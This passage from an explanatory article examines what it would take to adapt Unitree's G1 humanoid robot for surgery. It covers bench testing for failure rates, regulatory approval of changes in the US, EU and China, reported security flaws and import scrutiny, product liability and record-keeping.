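Engineers can estimate how many trouble-free operations it takes to rule out a given failure rate. If each operation has a chance *p* of a dangerous failure, the chance of none in *n* operations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives approximately

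*n* = 3 / *p*

To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in 1,000 operations, a team would need about 3,000 operations without such a failure. The team could do most of them on a bench, with the robot draped, warm and working against realistic loads. Bench tests can't reproduce everything that happens in a patient, but they could show whether the robot still overheats.

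Surgeons and trainees rated the G1's clinical readiness at 2.5 out of 5, but they were judging a prototype that needed repeated recalibration. A company could improve it considerably before the first trial in people. However, the company's tests would count only for the version tested, which is a problem for a robot built on a commercial product that the manufacturer may change.

### Changes to a commercial robot

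Unitree can replace a motor or update the G1's software at any time, which is an advantage for most customers. But in a surgical robot, a slightly slower motor could increase the delay, and a new balance program could shift the base during an operation.

The maker of an authorised device must assess every change and seek FDA authorisation again before making one that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Johnson & Johnson must also report each year on Ottava's smaller changes and explain why it made them. The FDA can approve some planned changes in advance, which would suit regular software improvements, but the company must describe the changes and how it will test them.

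A company adapting the G1 would therefore need Unitree to warn it of changes, or to supply a fixed version for years. Otherwise it would have to test each new batch. A fixed version would lose some of the benefit of mass production, because Unitree would have to keep making old parts for a few surgical customers after it had changed its ordinary robots.

### Europe and China

In the European Union, companies seeking approval for a surgical robot apply to independent organisations called notified bodies rather than to a single agency. These bodies review the technical and clinical evidence and inspect how the company controls quality. A robot that passes can carry the CE mark.

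European law also lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without going through a notified body, under certain conditions. A hospital that adapted a humanoid this way couldn't produce it on an industrial scale. It would also have to justify why no equivalent device on the market could meet its patients' needs, which would be difficult for gallbladder surgery because da Vinci, Versius and Dexter are already on sale.

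China's regulator puts robots for keyhole surgery in class III, its highest-risk class. It offers faster review for some innovative devices, and in July 2025 it announced measures to support advanced ones, including medical robots. Devices that get faster review still need evidence. Linyan has begun talking to the regulator about its surgical humanoid, but still has to agree with it on what that evidence should be.

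### Security flaws and Chinese robots

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a serious flaw in the Bluetooth setup system of several Unitree robots, including the G1. Someone nearby could use it to take full control of a robot, and a compromised robot could attack other robots within range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates. Researchers at Alias Robotics separately reported that a G1 regularly sent data about itself to servers in China without notifying the user.

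A hospital could reduce these risks by switching off wireless connections and putting the robot on an isolated network, which would be reasonable when the console is in the same room. Remote surgery needs an outside connection, so good encryption and strict control over who can send commands matter much more.

Since 2023, American law has required makers of connected medical devices to list the software components in each device and explain how they will find and fix security flaws. A company adapting the G1 for surgery would need much of this information from Unitree. It would also have to fix flaws quickly while still running the tests that any change to a surgical robot requires.

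Some American politicians object to Chinese robots in general. In May 2025 leaders of the House committee on China asked the government to investigate Unitree, citing alleged military links and an earlier security flaw. In September 2025 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations can lead to tariffs or other import limits.

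Import limits would affect any American hospital that wanted a G1, while a ban on federal purchases would directly affect only government buyers, such as military and veterans' hospitals. Private hospitals might still hesitate to build a surgical service around a robot whose parts and updates could become unavailable. This risk comes from where the G1 is made and doesn't apply to humanoids in general, although a robot made elsewhere would probably cost more.

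### Who is liable

The G1's short reach may have contributed to the bleeding in the second pig operation. If the same thing happened to a patient, it could be hard to assign blame. Lawyers could blame the surgeon for pulling too far, or the company that adapted the robot for not adding a warning. Unitree could answer that it never sold the G1 for surgery and told buyers not to make dangerous modifications.

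In the United States, an injured patient could sue the surgeon and hospital for negligent care, and the companies involved for a defective product or inadequate warnings. The company that sold the finished surgical system would be the most obvious defendant in a product claim. Unitree would face a greater risk of liability if one of its parts was faulty or if it had helped design the surgical version. If a hospital adapted a Unitree G1 itself, there would be no surgical system seller to share liability with the hospital.

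Makers of dedicated robots can face such claims too. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court held that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital that bought its da Vinci about the robot's dangers, even though it had warned the surgeon. A company selling humanoids would have at least as much to warn hospitals about, including what happens when the robot overheats or loses track of a port.

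A new European Union law on defective products covers those put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and it holds a business responsible as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it. A company that turned a general-purpose humanoid into a surgical robot would struggle to avoid responsibility by blaming Unitree.

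Good records would make these disputes easier to settle. The system should store the surgeon's commands, the camera video, the positions and loads of the robot's joints, and its estimates of where the ports are, all with synchronized timestamps. Investigators could then see whether the arm had followed the surgeon's hand, reached its limit or moved without a command.
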